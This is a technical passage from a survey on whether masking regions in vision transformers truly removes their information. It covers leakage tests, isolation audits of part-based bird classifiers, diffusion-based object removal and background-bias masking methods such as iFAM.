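Let $a$ and $b$ be the pixels of the two collars, and $u$ the shared surroundings. If removal is exact, then $z(a,u)=z(b,u)$, and therefore

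$$D(z(a,u))=D(z(b,u))\quad\text{for every decoder } D$$

The decoder may have learned enough about dogs to draw a perfect red collar without information from the region. But it would then draw the same collar in both reconstructions, because the surroundings are the same. Any systematic difference between the reconstructions must therefore come from the region.

To check whether the difference matches the real one, let $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ be the two reconstructions of the region. Compare how far each lies from the wrong collar and from the right one:

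$$S=\lVert\hat a-b\rVert^2+\lVert\hat b-a\rVert^2-\lVert\hat a-a\rVert^2-\lVert\hat b-b\rVert^2=2\,(\hat a-\hat b)\cdot(a-b)$$

The score is positive if the reconstructions differ in the same direction as the collars do. Anything the decoder produces in both reconstructions cancels out in $\hat a-\hat b$.

Suppose the colour is coded as +1 for red and −1 for blue. A decoder trained mostly on red collars outputs 0.6 for both. Its squared error on the red collar is 0.16, which looks like a successful recovery, but $S$ is 0. If a little colour leaks and the decoder outputs 0.65 for red and 0.55 for blue, the two pictures still look nearly the same, but $S$ is 2 × 0.10 × 2 = 0.4.

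A single pair could give a positive score by chance if the decoder or the computation involves randomness. Over 100 independent pairs, chance alone would give about 50 positive scores, with a standard deviation of 5, so 70 would be clear evidence of leakage.

Measuring only how much the reconstructions differ is less informative. When Rathjens and colleagues compared DETR's reconstructions of recoloured objects, the average difference shrank up to the encoder and rose again at the decoder. They think the increase came from distorted shapes, not from colours reappearing. In the collar test, such a difference would still prove that some information got through, but not that anyone could recover the colour.

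Several practical details can create a false difference:

- Resizing an image, or saving it as a JPEG, spreads a change in the collar to nearby pixels. It is safer to insert the collar after resizing and to use a lossless format. Subtracting one version from the other should give zero everywhere outside the masked patches.
- A red collar may cast a reddish tint on the fur. The two versions must share the same fur pixels, even if one of them then looks slightly unnatural.
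- If the objects have different shapes, one mask must cover both. A segmentation program that draws a new mask for each version would reveal the shape.
- Some decoders start from random noise. Both versions need the same noise, and running one version twice shows how much the output varies for other reasons.

The decoder's training images also affect what the test can detect. A decoder trained on ordinary photographs can reduce its loss by learning what usually fills the region, and it may then ignore a faint trace of what was really there. If the training images instead combine objects and surroundings at random, as in a probe test with a randomised attribute, guessing from the surroundings gives only an average object, and the decoder can do better only by using leaked content.

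Two identical reconstructions don't prove removal, because the decoder may have missed the trace. A direct comparison of the kept tokens is more sensitive, and the reconstruction can then show what kind of content any difference represents. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, make such a comparison between an image and a matched version without one visual cue, such as the original background behind a bird. For each token $i$ in a layer, they measure the length of the difference between the two versions, $d_i$, and calculate the share that lies in the cue's own tokens $R$:

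$$L=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}d_i}{\sum_i d_i}$$

An exact mask in every layer would keep the share $L$ at 1, because none of the other tokens would change. In the ordinary image classifiers that Wang and Lu tested, $L$ fell with depth as the cue's effect spread to other tokens. The value of $L$ can be misleading, though, because a few tokens with very long vectors can dominate both sums.

### The missing experiment

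No published study seems to have suppressed a chosen region in a frozen vision transformer and then tried to reconstruct it. The closest work is a privacy study, *Position Matters* (Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi, 2026), in which a device runs the first layers of a vision transformer and sends the tokens to a server. To reduce computation, the device drops tokens at random or merges similar ones after each layer. The server then tries to recover the image by filling in the missing tokens with a masked autoencoder and decoding the result. The study found that the server could still recover much of the image when enough informative tokens remained.

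The dropped tokens had already taken part in at least one layer, so the remaining tokens could have contained their content. The masked autoencoder could also have predicted that content without having a copy of it. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and it doesn't target any particular object.

For a hard mask in every layer, the outcome of the paired-object test follows from the proof. For late masking or a soft mask, the probe results suggest that the two reconstructions will probably differ, but nobody has measured how much of an object would become visible.

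### What blocked attention leaves in an image generator

Image generators provide related evidence, because content that survives inside them can appear in the finished picture. A diffusion model starts from a noisy image and removes the noise in steps, predicting the clean image at each step. To erase an object from a photograph, several methods add noise to the photograph and then stop the model from attending to the object's area, which should make the model fill that area with background.

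*ReState* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on generators trained to finish in four steps instead of about 50. Even with a hard mask, remnants in the shape of the object often remained. Lee and colleagues attribute this to timing, since the first step determines much of the area's content but blocking attention has most of its effect in later steps. In the generator SDXL-Turbo, blocking attention in the first step alone had no statistically significant effect on the final image, but moving the model's prediction towards the background by the same amount did.

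The starting state probably contributes as well, because it includes a noisy copy of the object in the area the model should fill. Masking attention to that area doesn't erase this copy, just as it doesn't erase the content of a vision transformer's masked tokens. These generators also contain convolutions, which carry content between neighbouring positions without attention.

Lee and colleagues therefore correct the state directly. At each step, they move the predicted clean image $\hat x$ inside the mask towards a background estimate $B$:

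$$\tilde x=\hat x+\omega\,(B-\hat x),\qquad \omega=\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{1+\lambda\sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise that will remain after the step, and $\lambda$ is 8. For each masked position, $B$ averages the 1% of background positions with the most similar features. At SDXL-Turbo's noise levels, $\omega$ is about 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0 in the four steps, so the first correction replaces almost the whole prediction. The last step has no correction, which lets the model generate fine detail.

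The next table compares the results with real photographs of the same scenes without the object. The measure, PSNR, is higher when the filled area is closer to the real background, and an increase of 3 decibels (dB) means about half the squared error.

| Method in SDXL-Turbo | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 9.86 |
| Attention blocked in the last step | 12.15 |
| Attention blocked in all steps | 15.50 |
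| State corrected, attention not blocked | 17.62 |
| Both in all steps | 18.75 |
| Both, with the real background as $B$ | 22.32 |

Correcting the state worked better than blocking attention, and combining them worked best. Blocking helped mostly in the last step, where there is no correction. SDXL, the slower model that SDXL-Turbo is based on, reached 17.86 dB in 50 steps with blocked attention alone, so the failure of blocking alone is partly specific to generators trained to finish in a few steps.

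PSNR doesn't measure removal directly, because a wrong guess about the background lowers it even if no trace of the object remains. The jump to 22.32 dB with the real background suggests that wrong guesses cause much of the remaining error. A high score doesn't guarantee removal either. ReState chooses $B$ by comparing features at positions that started with a copy of the object, so a different object could lead to a different background. After the first step, 28% of the noisy starting state also carries over into the next one. Putting two different objects under the same mask, with the same starting noise, would show whether the finished pictures still depend on the masked object.

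## Testing whether the prediction still depends on the region

Probes and reconstructions can show that a network still holds information about a dog's collar, but not whether its prediction depends on that information. To find out, a researcher has to change the collar, or the tokens that carry its content, and check whether the output changes.

### Why encoded content may go unused

A token's content affects the prediction only if a later step uses it. In a vision transformer that classifies from the class token, the patch tokens output by the last layer have no effect on the prediction, however much information they contain.

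Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a Base-size vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes in simple images. They used activation patching, which copies chosen tokens from the network's run on one image into its run on another. They also trained linear probes at each layer to predict the count from a single token.

| Token | Middle layers | Last layers |
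|---|---|---|
| Patch token of a shape | Probe inaccurate, but patching changes the answer | Probe over 90% accurate, but patching has no effect |
| Class token | Probe over 90% accurate, but patching has no effect | Patching changes the answer |

In one test, they took an image with two shapes and a second version with one of them erased. When they copied the remaining shape's middle-layer token from the first run into the second, the answer changed from one to two. That shape looked the same in both images, so its token must have held information about the other shape. The model used this leaked information, although the probe could hardly detect it. The experiment covers only 20 image pairs, and with more shapes, copying the token often moved the answer only part of the way toward the first run's answer.

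*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap. Removing features that both a probe and the model relied on changed the model's output substantially more often than removing features that only the probe relied on.

### Removing, keeping or swapping

There are three basic ways to test whether a prediction depends on a region:

- Remove the region and keep the surroundings. If the prediction changes, either it depended on the region or the model reacted to the gap.
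- Remove the surroundings and keep the region. If the prediction stays the same, the region is sufficient for it.
- Swap the region's content for another object and keep the surroundings. If the prediction changes, it depends on what the region contains.

Testing a region by removing it can miss evidence the region provides if the rest of the image is enough for the same prediction. Suppose a classifier answers "dog" if it detects either a collar or a leash. In a photograph with both, removing either one alone doesn't change the answer. Keeping only the collar shows that it is enough for the classifier to answer "dog".

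A swap matches the definition of removal, $z(r,u)=z(r',u)$, most closely. The researcher uses the same pair of photographs as in the reconstruction test, one with a red collar and one with a blue collar, but compares the scores of all classes. If the score for "dog" is 4.1 with the red collar and 3.8 with the blue one, the output still depends on the collar, even though the answer is "dog" both times. As a control, the researcher can paste in a second red collar. If this changes the scores as much as the blue collar does, the cause may be the pasting and not the colour.

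### The isolation audit

Tomczyk and colleagues designed an audit for classifiers that explain a decision by attributing evidence to parts of the image. To encode each part, the audit drops all other patch tokens and passes the part's own through every layer with the class and register tokens. As long as the division into parts stays fixed, a part's features then can't contain information from other parts' pixels.

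The audit first measures accuracy with the classifier's parameters unchanged. It then retrains the last layers and the final classification step on isolated parts and measures accuracy again.

Two further measures use ordinary images with some areas painted over. Let $e_n$ be the evidence that the classifier credits to part $n$ of the unaltered image. Let $a_n$ be the evidence it credits to that part when every *other* part is painted over, and $b_n$ the evidence when *only* part $n$ is painted over. With the total $T=\sum_n|e_n|$, the measures are

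$$\text{cross-part conflation}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_n|a_n-e_n|,\qquad \text{retained evidence}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_n|b_n|$$

Cross-part conflation measures how much a part's evidence changes when the other parts disappear. Retained evidence measures how much is left when the part itself disappears. Suppose a classifier credits 6 points to a bird's head and 4 to its wing:

| Part | Whole bird visible | Only this part visible | Only this part painted over |
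|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Wing | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The conflation is (1 + 2)/10 = 30%, and the retained evidence is (4 + 3)/10 = 70%. If all the evidence came from the parts themselves, the conflation would be 0%.

Tomczyk and colleagues audited six classifiers. Five, including PDiscoFormer and a method by Zhu and colleagues, compare image regions with learned parts or prototypes (typical examples of a part). The sixth, SOP, already encodes groups of features separately. The table gives percentages for the 200 bird species in CUB, with the average colour as the paint.

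| Classifier | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, isolated | Accuracy, retrained | Conflation | Retained evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 49.0 | 83.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 33.9 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 82.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 42.8 | 66.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 | 20.7 | 85.6 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 1.7 | 11.6 |

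Isolation lowered the accuracy of the first five classifiers by 33 to 82 percentage points. ProtoViT's accuracy fell close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. SOP lost only 5 points.

The researchers also painted over parts with blur and with noise. Across all three methods, the first five classifiers had a conflation of 8% to 52% and retained 62% to 108% of a part's evidence after its own pixels were removed. The retained evidence can exceed 100% because painting over a part sometimes increases the evidence credited to it, as blurring did for PDiscoFormer.

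Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that the retained evidence comes from the rest of the image, but the measure alone doesn't prove this. A classifier that gave every part 5 points in every image would also retain 100%, without using any information from the image. ProtoViT's evidence changed little when the part disappeared, and also when the other parts disappeared instead. The part and its surroundings may provide the same evidence, or the scores may contain a large constant.

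### A classifier built from isolated parts

Tomczyk and colleagues also built a classifier, IsoPartFormer, that keeps the parts separate:

1. A frozen network finds the object's outline and divides the object into six parts, without using part labels.
2. Each part passes through a DINOv2 network with 40 layers on its own. The first 36 layers stay frozen, and training adapts the last four to isolated parts.
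3. The classifier averages the part's patch tokens and compares the result with a learned prototype of that part for each class.
4. Each of the 15 pairs of parts also passes through the last four layers together, so that the classifier can use relations between parts. It credits this evidence to the pair.

The score for class $c$ is the sum of these comparisons:

$$z_c=\sum_k s\,w_k\left(\cos(f_k,P_{ck})-1\right)+\frac{s'}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\left(\cos(f_{uv},Q_{c,uv})-1\right)$$

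Here $f_k$ is the averaged vector of part $k$, $P_{ck}$ its prototype for class $c$, and $w_k$ the share of the object's area that the part covers. The vectors $f_{uv}$ and $Q_{c,uv}$ are the equivalents for a pair, $E$ is the set of pairs, and $s$ and $s'$ are learned scales. A perfect match contributes 0, and any worse match contributes a negative number.

IsoPartFormer classified 91.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 92.6% for the same design with full attention between the parts. On the aircraft and car benchmarks, isolation lowered accuracy by 3.1 and 1.7 points, respectively. Conflation was 20.4% with full attention and zero with isolation. Retained evidence fell from 86.0% to 5.9%, and the remaining 5.9% must come from the painted area itself. When the part was blurred instead of painted over, retained evidence was 18.8%, probably because blurring leaves some of the part visible.

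On 200 test images, the researchers compared the contribution each classifier assigned to a part with the actual effect of removing that part. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both give the same order, was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the other classifiers. IsoPartFormer's design should produce a high correlation, because removing a part changes only that part's term and the terms for pairs that include it. SOP scored 0.04 despite its low conflation, so encoding regions separately isn't enough to make an explanation accurate.

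In the swap test, the researchers replaced one part with the same part from an image of another class, such as one bird's head with the head of another species. The evidence attributed to the new part favoured the original class in at most 0.5% of cases and the donor's class in 57% to 80%, depending on the dataset. If information from the rest of the bird had leaked into the evidence attributed to the new head, that evidence could still have favoured the original species.

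The terms of the other parts changed by at most 0.044. One possible reason is that $w_k$ is a share of the object's total area, so a larger head reduces the wing's share and therefore the weight of the wing's term. Pixels outside a part can also affect where its boundary lies, because the network computes each mask from the whole image.

### Missing evidence or unfamiliar input?

A classifier might fail on isolated parts because it has lost leaked evidence, or because it has never seen such input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the input values in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on such images reached 63.53%. Missing information could therefore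 explain at most about 13 of the 76 points lost.

Retraining gives a similar result for PDiscoFormer, which regained 29.2 of the 32.9 points it had lost in isolation, so isolated parts evidently contain enough information for most of its accuracy. But retraining can't show what the original classifier used, because the new one may have learned to use details that the old one ignored. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) adds that features left in an image after removal can still reveal the object, which distorts the retrained accuracy.

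Extra training can also raise accuracy by itself. PDiscoFormer's accuracy on photographs of aircraft rose from 50.6% to 84.7% after retraining on isolated parts. Isolation added no information, so the new training probably explains much of the gain. A fair comparison would give the original classifier the same extra training with full attention. The researchers made such a comparison for IsoPartFormer, and the two accuracies on birds were 92.6% and 91.9%, a difference of 0.7 points.

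ProtoViT regained only 14.7 of its 81.8 lost points. This could mean that it relies on leaked evidence, but retraining changed only the last layers, so the earlier ones could not adapt to isolated regions. Tomczyk and colleagues argue that their procedure did not cause the collapse, because ProtoViT reached 44.8% when they used IsoPartFormer's parts as its regions. This result shows that ProtoViT can process isolated regions to some extent, and that more than half of the collapse depended on which regions they isolated.

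Painting over part of an image avoids one source of unfamiliarity, because the network still receives a full grid of tokens, but the fill itself is unusual. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared common ways of filling a removed area, such as a constant colour, noise and a local average. None of them removed the information without making the image unfamiliar to the network. With most fills, the network confidently predicted a class even when the fill covered the entire image.

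The choice of paint also affects the audit's results. PDiscoFormer's conflation was 43% with the average colour and 21% with blur. An unfamiliar fill could inflate this measure, because painted surroundings may disturb a part's features even if no useful evidence has disappeared. Such a disturbance is a less convincing explanation for retained evidence, since it would have to leave most of the part's score intact. The comparison between the two versions of IsoPartFormer is stronger still, because both received the same kind of painted images. One retained 86.0% of the evidence and the other 5.9%, so the difference must come from allowing attention between parts.

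The most direct answer to the objection comes from Tomczyk and colleagues, who used a frozen DINOv2 network to classify birds by comparing parts with prototypes. Accuracy was 89.9% with full attention and 89.2% with isolated parts. If isolated parts were very unfamiliar input, accuracy should have fallen much further, because none of the network's 40 layers had adapted to them. Isolation also removed the 8.2% conflation and raised the score for how well claimed contributions matched actual effects from 0.53 to 0.85.

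This test shows that isolation doesn't have to damage a network's features, but the result may not hold for ProtoViT, which used a much smaller network and different regions. The test also shows that a classifier can conflate parts while gaining less than a point of accuracy from the attention between them. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that the classifiers' explanations are unreliable than that their accuracy depends on leakage.

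### Copying patch tokens into a blank image

Painting over pixels changes the input to every layer. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, change the tokens instead. Their method, CAAP, runs the network on a photograph $x$ and on a blank image $x_0$. For each patch $p$, it takes the tokens of that patch and its eight neighbours from the photograph and puts them into the blank image's run:

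$$h_j^{\ell}=\begin{cases}h_j^{\ell}(x)&\text{if } j\in S(p)\\ h_j^{\ell}(x_0)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $h_j^{\ell}$ is patch token $j$ after layer $\ell$, and $S(p)$ contains the nine tokens. CAAP does this in the first two-thirds of the layers (16 of 24 in a Large model). The class token attends to this mixture, and its final score for the chosen class becomes the patch's score.

The result measures how much evidence the *tokens* at that location provide. Those tokens have already attended to the rest of the photograph, so the tokens over a patch of grass can score highly for "dog".

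This may partly explain the results for DINOv2. Izadi and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring point lay on the object. For the Large DINOv2 model, it did in 41% of photographs, compared with 73% to 83% for three other Large models. Large DINOv2 models are known to store information about the whole image in background tokens, but Izadi and colleagues didn't test whether these tokens caused the misses.

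To compare CAAP with simpler methods, the researchers deleted pixels in the order each method ranked them and averaged the model's class score over the deletions. A lower average means the method found the important pixels sooner. On a large CLIP model, CAAP averaged 34.4. Ranking patches by inserting their pixels into a blank image gave 43.9, and ranking them by deleting their pixels from the photograph gave 60.4. In the reverse test, which gradually reveals pixels and where higher is better, the three methods were much closer, at 75.9, 75.3 and 72.4 respectively. The paper also subtracts the first result from the second to get a combined score, but it lists 14.9 for pixel insertion where these figures give 31.4, which makes CAAP's lead look larger than it is.

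CAAP could help find leakage after suppression. A researcher could run the red-collar and blue-collar photographs with suppression on, copy the same fur tokens from each into the blank run, and compare the class scores. Because the fur pixels are identical, any difference must come from the collar. The test works only if some class score responds to the collar's colour.

Activation patching also has the unfamiliar-input problem, since a few real tokens among blank ones are a combination that the network doesn't normally produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's normal states for one class fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$,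 which is $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge.

Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But it can also activate a normally inactive pathway, and patching then changes the answer through that pathway. Grant and colleagues constructed artificial examples of this and found that three common intervention methods produce unnatural states. Researchers disagree about how often the problem matters in practice, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026).

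### Discarding tokens to find misleading cues

Sometimes nobody knows in advance which region a model should ignore. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* searches for such regions by dropping one patch token at a time before the first layer. The influence of token $k$ is the resulting fall in confidence in the correct class:

$$\Delta_k=\hat y-\hat y_{-k}$$

The M-TSI score then divides the largest influence of any token outside the object's bounding box by the largest influence of any token inside it. If dropping the most influential outside token lowers confidence by 0.06, and dropping the most influential inside token lowers it by 0.03, the M-TSI is 2. A value above 1 is a warning that the model relies on something other than the object. A second score, A-TSI, compares the average influences instead, which makes it less sensitive to a single influential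 patch.

The researchers tested three Base-size models on 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three classified correctly. The average M-TSI was 0.64 for a model trained with labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE, so training affected how much models with the same architecture relied on surroundings. The researchers used high scores to find some clear shortcuts, including reliance on watermarks and on the people in photographs of sports equipment. In mammograms, fine-tuned models sometimes relied on tissue outside the breast.

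A high score doesn't always mean that a cue is misleading. In one photograph of a rapeseed field, the bounding box covered only a few plants, so the method counted the rest of the field as surroundings. Small boxes also tend to raise the M-TSI by chance. If a ball fills one patch, the score compares that patch's influence with the largest among the 195 others, which is likely to be greater even if the differences are random.

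A patch can get a low score even when the prediction depends on a cue that covers many patches, such as grass. AtMan often failed in a similar way when it suppressed single patches of a panda. To test whether a prediction depends on the grass, a researcher has to drop all the grass tokens together.

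## Training a model to work without the region

A network trained with a region blocked adapts to incomplete images and can learn to rely on other evidence. But this requires choosing the region in every image, and that choice can itself carry information.

### Birds on the wrong background

In 2023, *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* compared early and late masking. Early masking blacks out the background before the image enters the network, while late masking sets the background's final patch tokens to zero. The researchers trained networks on 5,994 photographs from CUB to identify 200 bird species, then tested them on other CUB photographs and on versions with a different background. A segmentation network trained on CUB's bird outlines supplied the masks.

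They first kept a Base-size DINOv2 model frozen and trained only the final classifier, with and without early masking. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on | Original backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | Whole images | 89.2 | 76.7 |
| Whole images | Masked images | 87.7 | 83.0 |
| Masked images | Whole images | 88.4 | 82.2 |
| Masked images | Masked images | 90.1 | 86.9 |

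Blacking out the background lowered the first classifier's score on ordinary photographs by 1.5 points. Training on masked images more than recovered this loss, so the bird alone contained enough evidence to classify the image. This training also improved results on unmasked test images with swapped backgrounds.

The researchers then fine-tuned the whole network. The next table shows accuracy on swapped backgrounds for three readouts.

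| Readout | No mask | Late mask | Early mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token and patch average | 68.4 | 74.8 | 88.8 |
| Patch average only | 67.7 | 84.5 | 89.2 |
| Class token only | 71.4 | 80.5 | 88.6 |

Without a mask, fine-tuning lowered the first readout's accuracy from about 77% to 68.4%, although accuracy on ordinary photographs rose slightly. The network apparently learned more about which birds go with which backgrounds during the longer training.

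Early masking beat late masking by 14 points with the first readout but by less than 5 with the patch average. The last row is a reason for caution about the size of these gaps. The paper defines late masking as acting only on the patch grid, so it shouldn't affect a classifier that reads only the class token, yet that classifier scored 9 points higher with late masking than without. Either the mask also changed the class token in a way the paper doesn't describe, or scores vary a lot between training runs. It is more certain that early masking works better than late masking, because it scored higher with all three readouts after fine-tuning.

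A comparison with a convolutional network of similar size supports leakage as the cause. With both networks frozen, late masking raised the convolutional network's accuracy on swapped backgrounds from 66.0% to 78.0%, close to the 80.1% it reached with early masking, but did not improve the vision transformer's accuracy. A convolutional network's features mostly describe their own surroundings, so discarding the background's features removes more of the background's content than it does in the transformer.

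### Learning the mask from class labels

Few image collections come with outlines. Aniraj and colleagues designed their two-stage model, iFAM (short for "inherently faithful attention maps"), to learn a mask from class labels alone. It uses two vision transformers that both start from DINOv2, and works as follows:

1. The first network, the selector, receives the whole image. It uses PDiscoFormer to divide the image into $K$ foreground parts and a background. Each patch gets a weight for every part and for the background, and these weights add up to one.
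2. iFAM assigns each patch to the option with the largest weight. It then merges the foreground parts into a binary mask, with 1 for patches to keep and 0 for patches to discard.
3. The second network, the predictor, applies this as a hard mask in every layer, which also stops its register tokens from reading the discarded patches.
4. The predictor names the class. During training, its errors adjust both networks.

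Step 2 interferes with step 4 because a small change in a patch's foreground weight usually doesn't change the mask. Suppose there is one foreground part and a patch has a foreground weight of 0.45. Raising the weight to 0.46 leaves the patch masked and the predictor's error unchanged, so there is no training signal to show that keeping the patch might help. Straight-through masks, which the part-leakage tests also used, solve this problem. The patch stays blocked, but the training signal is computed as if the mask rose smoothly with the weight. If the signal indicates that keeping the patch would probably reduce the error, training can raise the weight until it passes 0.5 and the patch becomes visible. The signal is approximate because it assumes a partly open mask, which the predictor never used.

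### How much the second stage adds

Aniraj and colleagues tested iFAM on the birds with swapped backgrounds and on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs. In MetaShift's training images, most dogs are outdoors and most cats indoors, while all the test images are indoors. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the hardest group, taken to be the one whose combination of animal and background is rarest in training. The table gives percentages, mostly for versions with four parts.

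| Version | Birds, original backgrounds | Birds, swapped backgrounds | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFAM | 90.1 | 86.1 | 88.6 |
| Soft masks | 90.6 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| Predictor frozen | 89.1 | 83.7 | 85.0 |
| One part, no part-shaping losses | 90.3 | 80.2 | 79.1 |
| No second stage | 89.1 | 76.0 | 75.5 |

The second stage raised iFAM's accuracy on swapped backgrounds by 10 points, bringing it close to the 88.8% that early masking reached with supervised masks. It did not reduce accuracy on the original backgrounds.

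Soft masks lost only 0.4 points on the birds and 2.3 on MetaShift. Aniraj and colleagues conclude that strict removal is necessary to prevent leakage. It is necessary to guarantee that nothing leaks, but these results suggest that most of the gain in robustness comes from masking early, even if the mask is soft. The selector's training pushes its weights towards 0 or 1, so the soft masks may have been nearly hard. In the part-leakage tests on faces and X-rays, neither hard nor soft masks were consistently better.

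The gain on MetaShift is less certain than it appears in the table. The paper lists the same scores for the single-stage model with four parts and with eight, so one of the labels may be wrong. With eight parts, iFAM's worst-group accuracy was 78.8%, only 3.3 points above the single-stage model instead of 13.1.

iFAM also did well on ImageNet-9, which compares accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class and onto random backgrounds. The difference was 2.4 points for iFAM and 6.0 for a DINOv2 model of the same size. On the unaltered photographs, iFAM was 0.6 points less accurate.

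The guarantee covers only the patches that the selector discards. On swapped backgrounds, the overlap between the four-part masks and the true bird outlines was 63.7 out of 100, so the selector often kept background objects or missed part of the bird. The predictor can use any background that the selector keeps.

### Dropping a part after training

Because the parts stay consistent across images, a person can look at a few examples and remove a part that covers the wrong thing. In the eight-part MetaShift model, one part covered indoor objects, which appear with cats in the training images. Discarding its patches before the second stage raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%.

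A second intervention removes individual patches. For each part, Aniraj and colleagues measured how far the features of its training patches lie from the part's learned prototype, then discarded any test patch farther away than 99% of the training patches. With both interventions, the score rose to 83.0%.

The same interventions helped the single-stage model much less, raising its worst-group accuracy only from 75.5% to 76.8%. Leakage between parts would produce such a small gain.

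Chest X-rays show the same contrast. In the SIIM-ACR dataset, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drainage tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. On the hardest group of patients, the single-stage model had an area under the ROC curve of 48.1 out of 100, no better than guessing, while iFAM scored 65.9. Removing unusual patches and a part over the central chest, where tubes often appear, raised iFAM's score to 69.0 but changed the single-stage model's by only 0.1. It also lowered iFAM's score over all patients from 92.1 to 91.1.

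Someone still has to notice the misleading part. Aniraj and colleagues suggest automating this by removing each part in turn and checking accuracy on a validation set. But if nearly all the cats in that set are also indoors, removing the indoor part may lower accuracy, in which case the part would be kept.

### When the mask gives away the answer

iFAM's selector processes the whole image, so the predictor can learn something from *which* patches the selector kept.

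Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, demonstrated an extreme case with handwritten digits. They trained L2X, an existing method in which a selector picks one pixel out of 784 and a predictor names the digit from that pixel alone. The predictor was right 96.0% of the time. One pixel can't show which digit someone wrote, so the selector must have recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position. When the researchers gave the same selections to an evaluator trained on randomly chosen pixels, accuracy fell to 11.4%, about what guessing among ten digits would give.

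They also proved that such codes can be the best solution to the training problem. If the image fully determines the class, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and training penalises each additional pixel selected, then the optimal selector picks at most one pixel per image.

An iFAM mask can encode a much longer message. The bird images have 37 × 37 = 1,369 patches, and the selector keeps or discards each one. Eight patches give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, enough to identify any of the 200 species. The selector could encode the species in eight patches along the bird's edge, and the result could look like an ordinary ragged outline.

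Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem exactly. A selection encodes the label $y$ if, for some set of patches $v$ with content $a$,

$$P(y\mid x_v=a,\;s=v)\neq P(y\mid x_v=a)$$

The right-hand side is what the visible patches reveal about the label. The left-hand side also includes what the selector's choice of these patches reveals. Suppose a selector keeps a bird's feet when the background is water and discards them when it is land. The predictor receives no water patches, but it can learn that visible feet mean a waterbird. Changing the background would then change the prediction, which the mask was meant to prevent.

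Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the two sources of information:

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

Here $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the masked image, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the visible content once the mask is known. The second is the information about the class in the mask itself. The third is zero whenever the masked image shows which pixels are missing, and then the mask's information counts in full. This is true of iFAM's predictor, because the kept tokens carry position embeddings. Rong and colleagues give the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right. A mask that follows the object reveals the answer even if no pixel of the object is visible.

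Aniraj and colleagues respond to this risk with part-shaping losses, which are extra training penalties that favour parts with distinct prototypes and a consistent meaning across images. These losses limit the selector's freedom to pick arbitrary patches. Without them, accuracy on swapped backgrounds fell from 86.1% to 80.2%, and worst-group accuracy on MetaShift fell from 88.6% to 79.1%. The researchers treat this as direct evidence for the losses, but the version without them also had one part instead of four, which may explain some of the drop. The lower scores also don't prove that the selector used a code, since it may have kept more background.

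The swapped backgrounds give better evidence on whether the masks encode the background for the predictor. If iFAM's masks had mainly done this, its accuracy could hardly have come within 3 points of the result with supervised masks. But this test can't detect a selector that recognises the bird and encodes its species in the mask. Such a model would stay accurate on any background, yet the visible patches would not be the real reason for its answer.

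REAL-X, a method by Jethani and colleagues, keeps the predictor from learning to read the class from the mask itself. It trains the predictor only on random masks, which carry no information about the class, and trains the selector to work with that predictor. On the digits, accuracy was 93.8%, and the independent evaluator still scored 86.7% on the selected pixels.

Puli and colleagues prove that only selections without a code can reach that evaluator's best possible score. But if a selector can keep only a few features, there may be no selection that reaches that score, and a selection with a code can then rank above one without a code. They propose a stricter test, STRIPE-X, which directly penalises the extra information in the choice of features.

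A fixed selector also prevents the two networks from developing a code together, because training the predictor doesn't change the selector. Its mask can still depend on the background by accident. Aniraj and colleagues used FOUND, a ready-made detector of prominent objects, as the fixed selector. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 97.0% for iFAM, which trains the two networks jointly.

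### Two passes and missing context

iFAM needs more computation because every image passes through two networks. Aniraj and colleagues estimate 17.5 billion arithmetic operations for an ordinary Base-size model on a small image. If the object covers 30% of the image and the program drops the other tokens, the second pass adds about 5.3 billion, for a total of 22.8 billion. A program that masks the tokens without dropping them would need about 35 billion. Training can't save much by dropping tokens, because the straight-through signal has to estimate the effect of keeping them.

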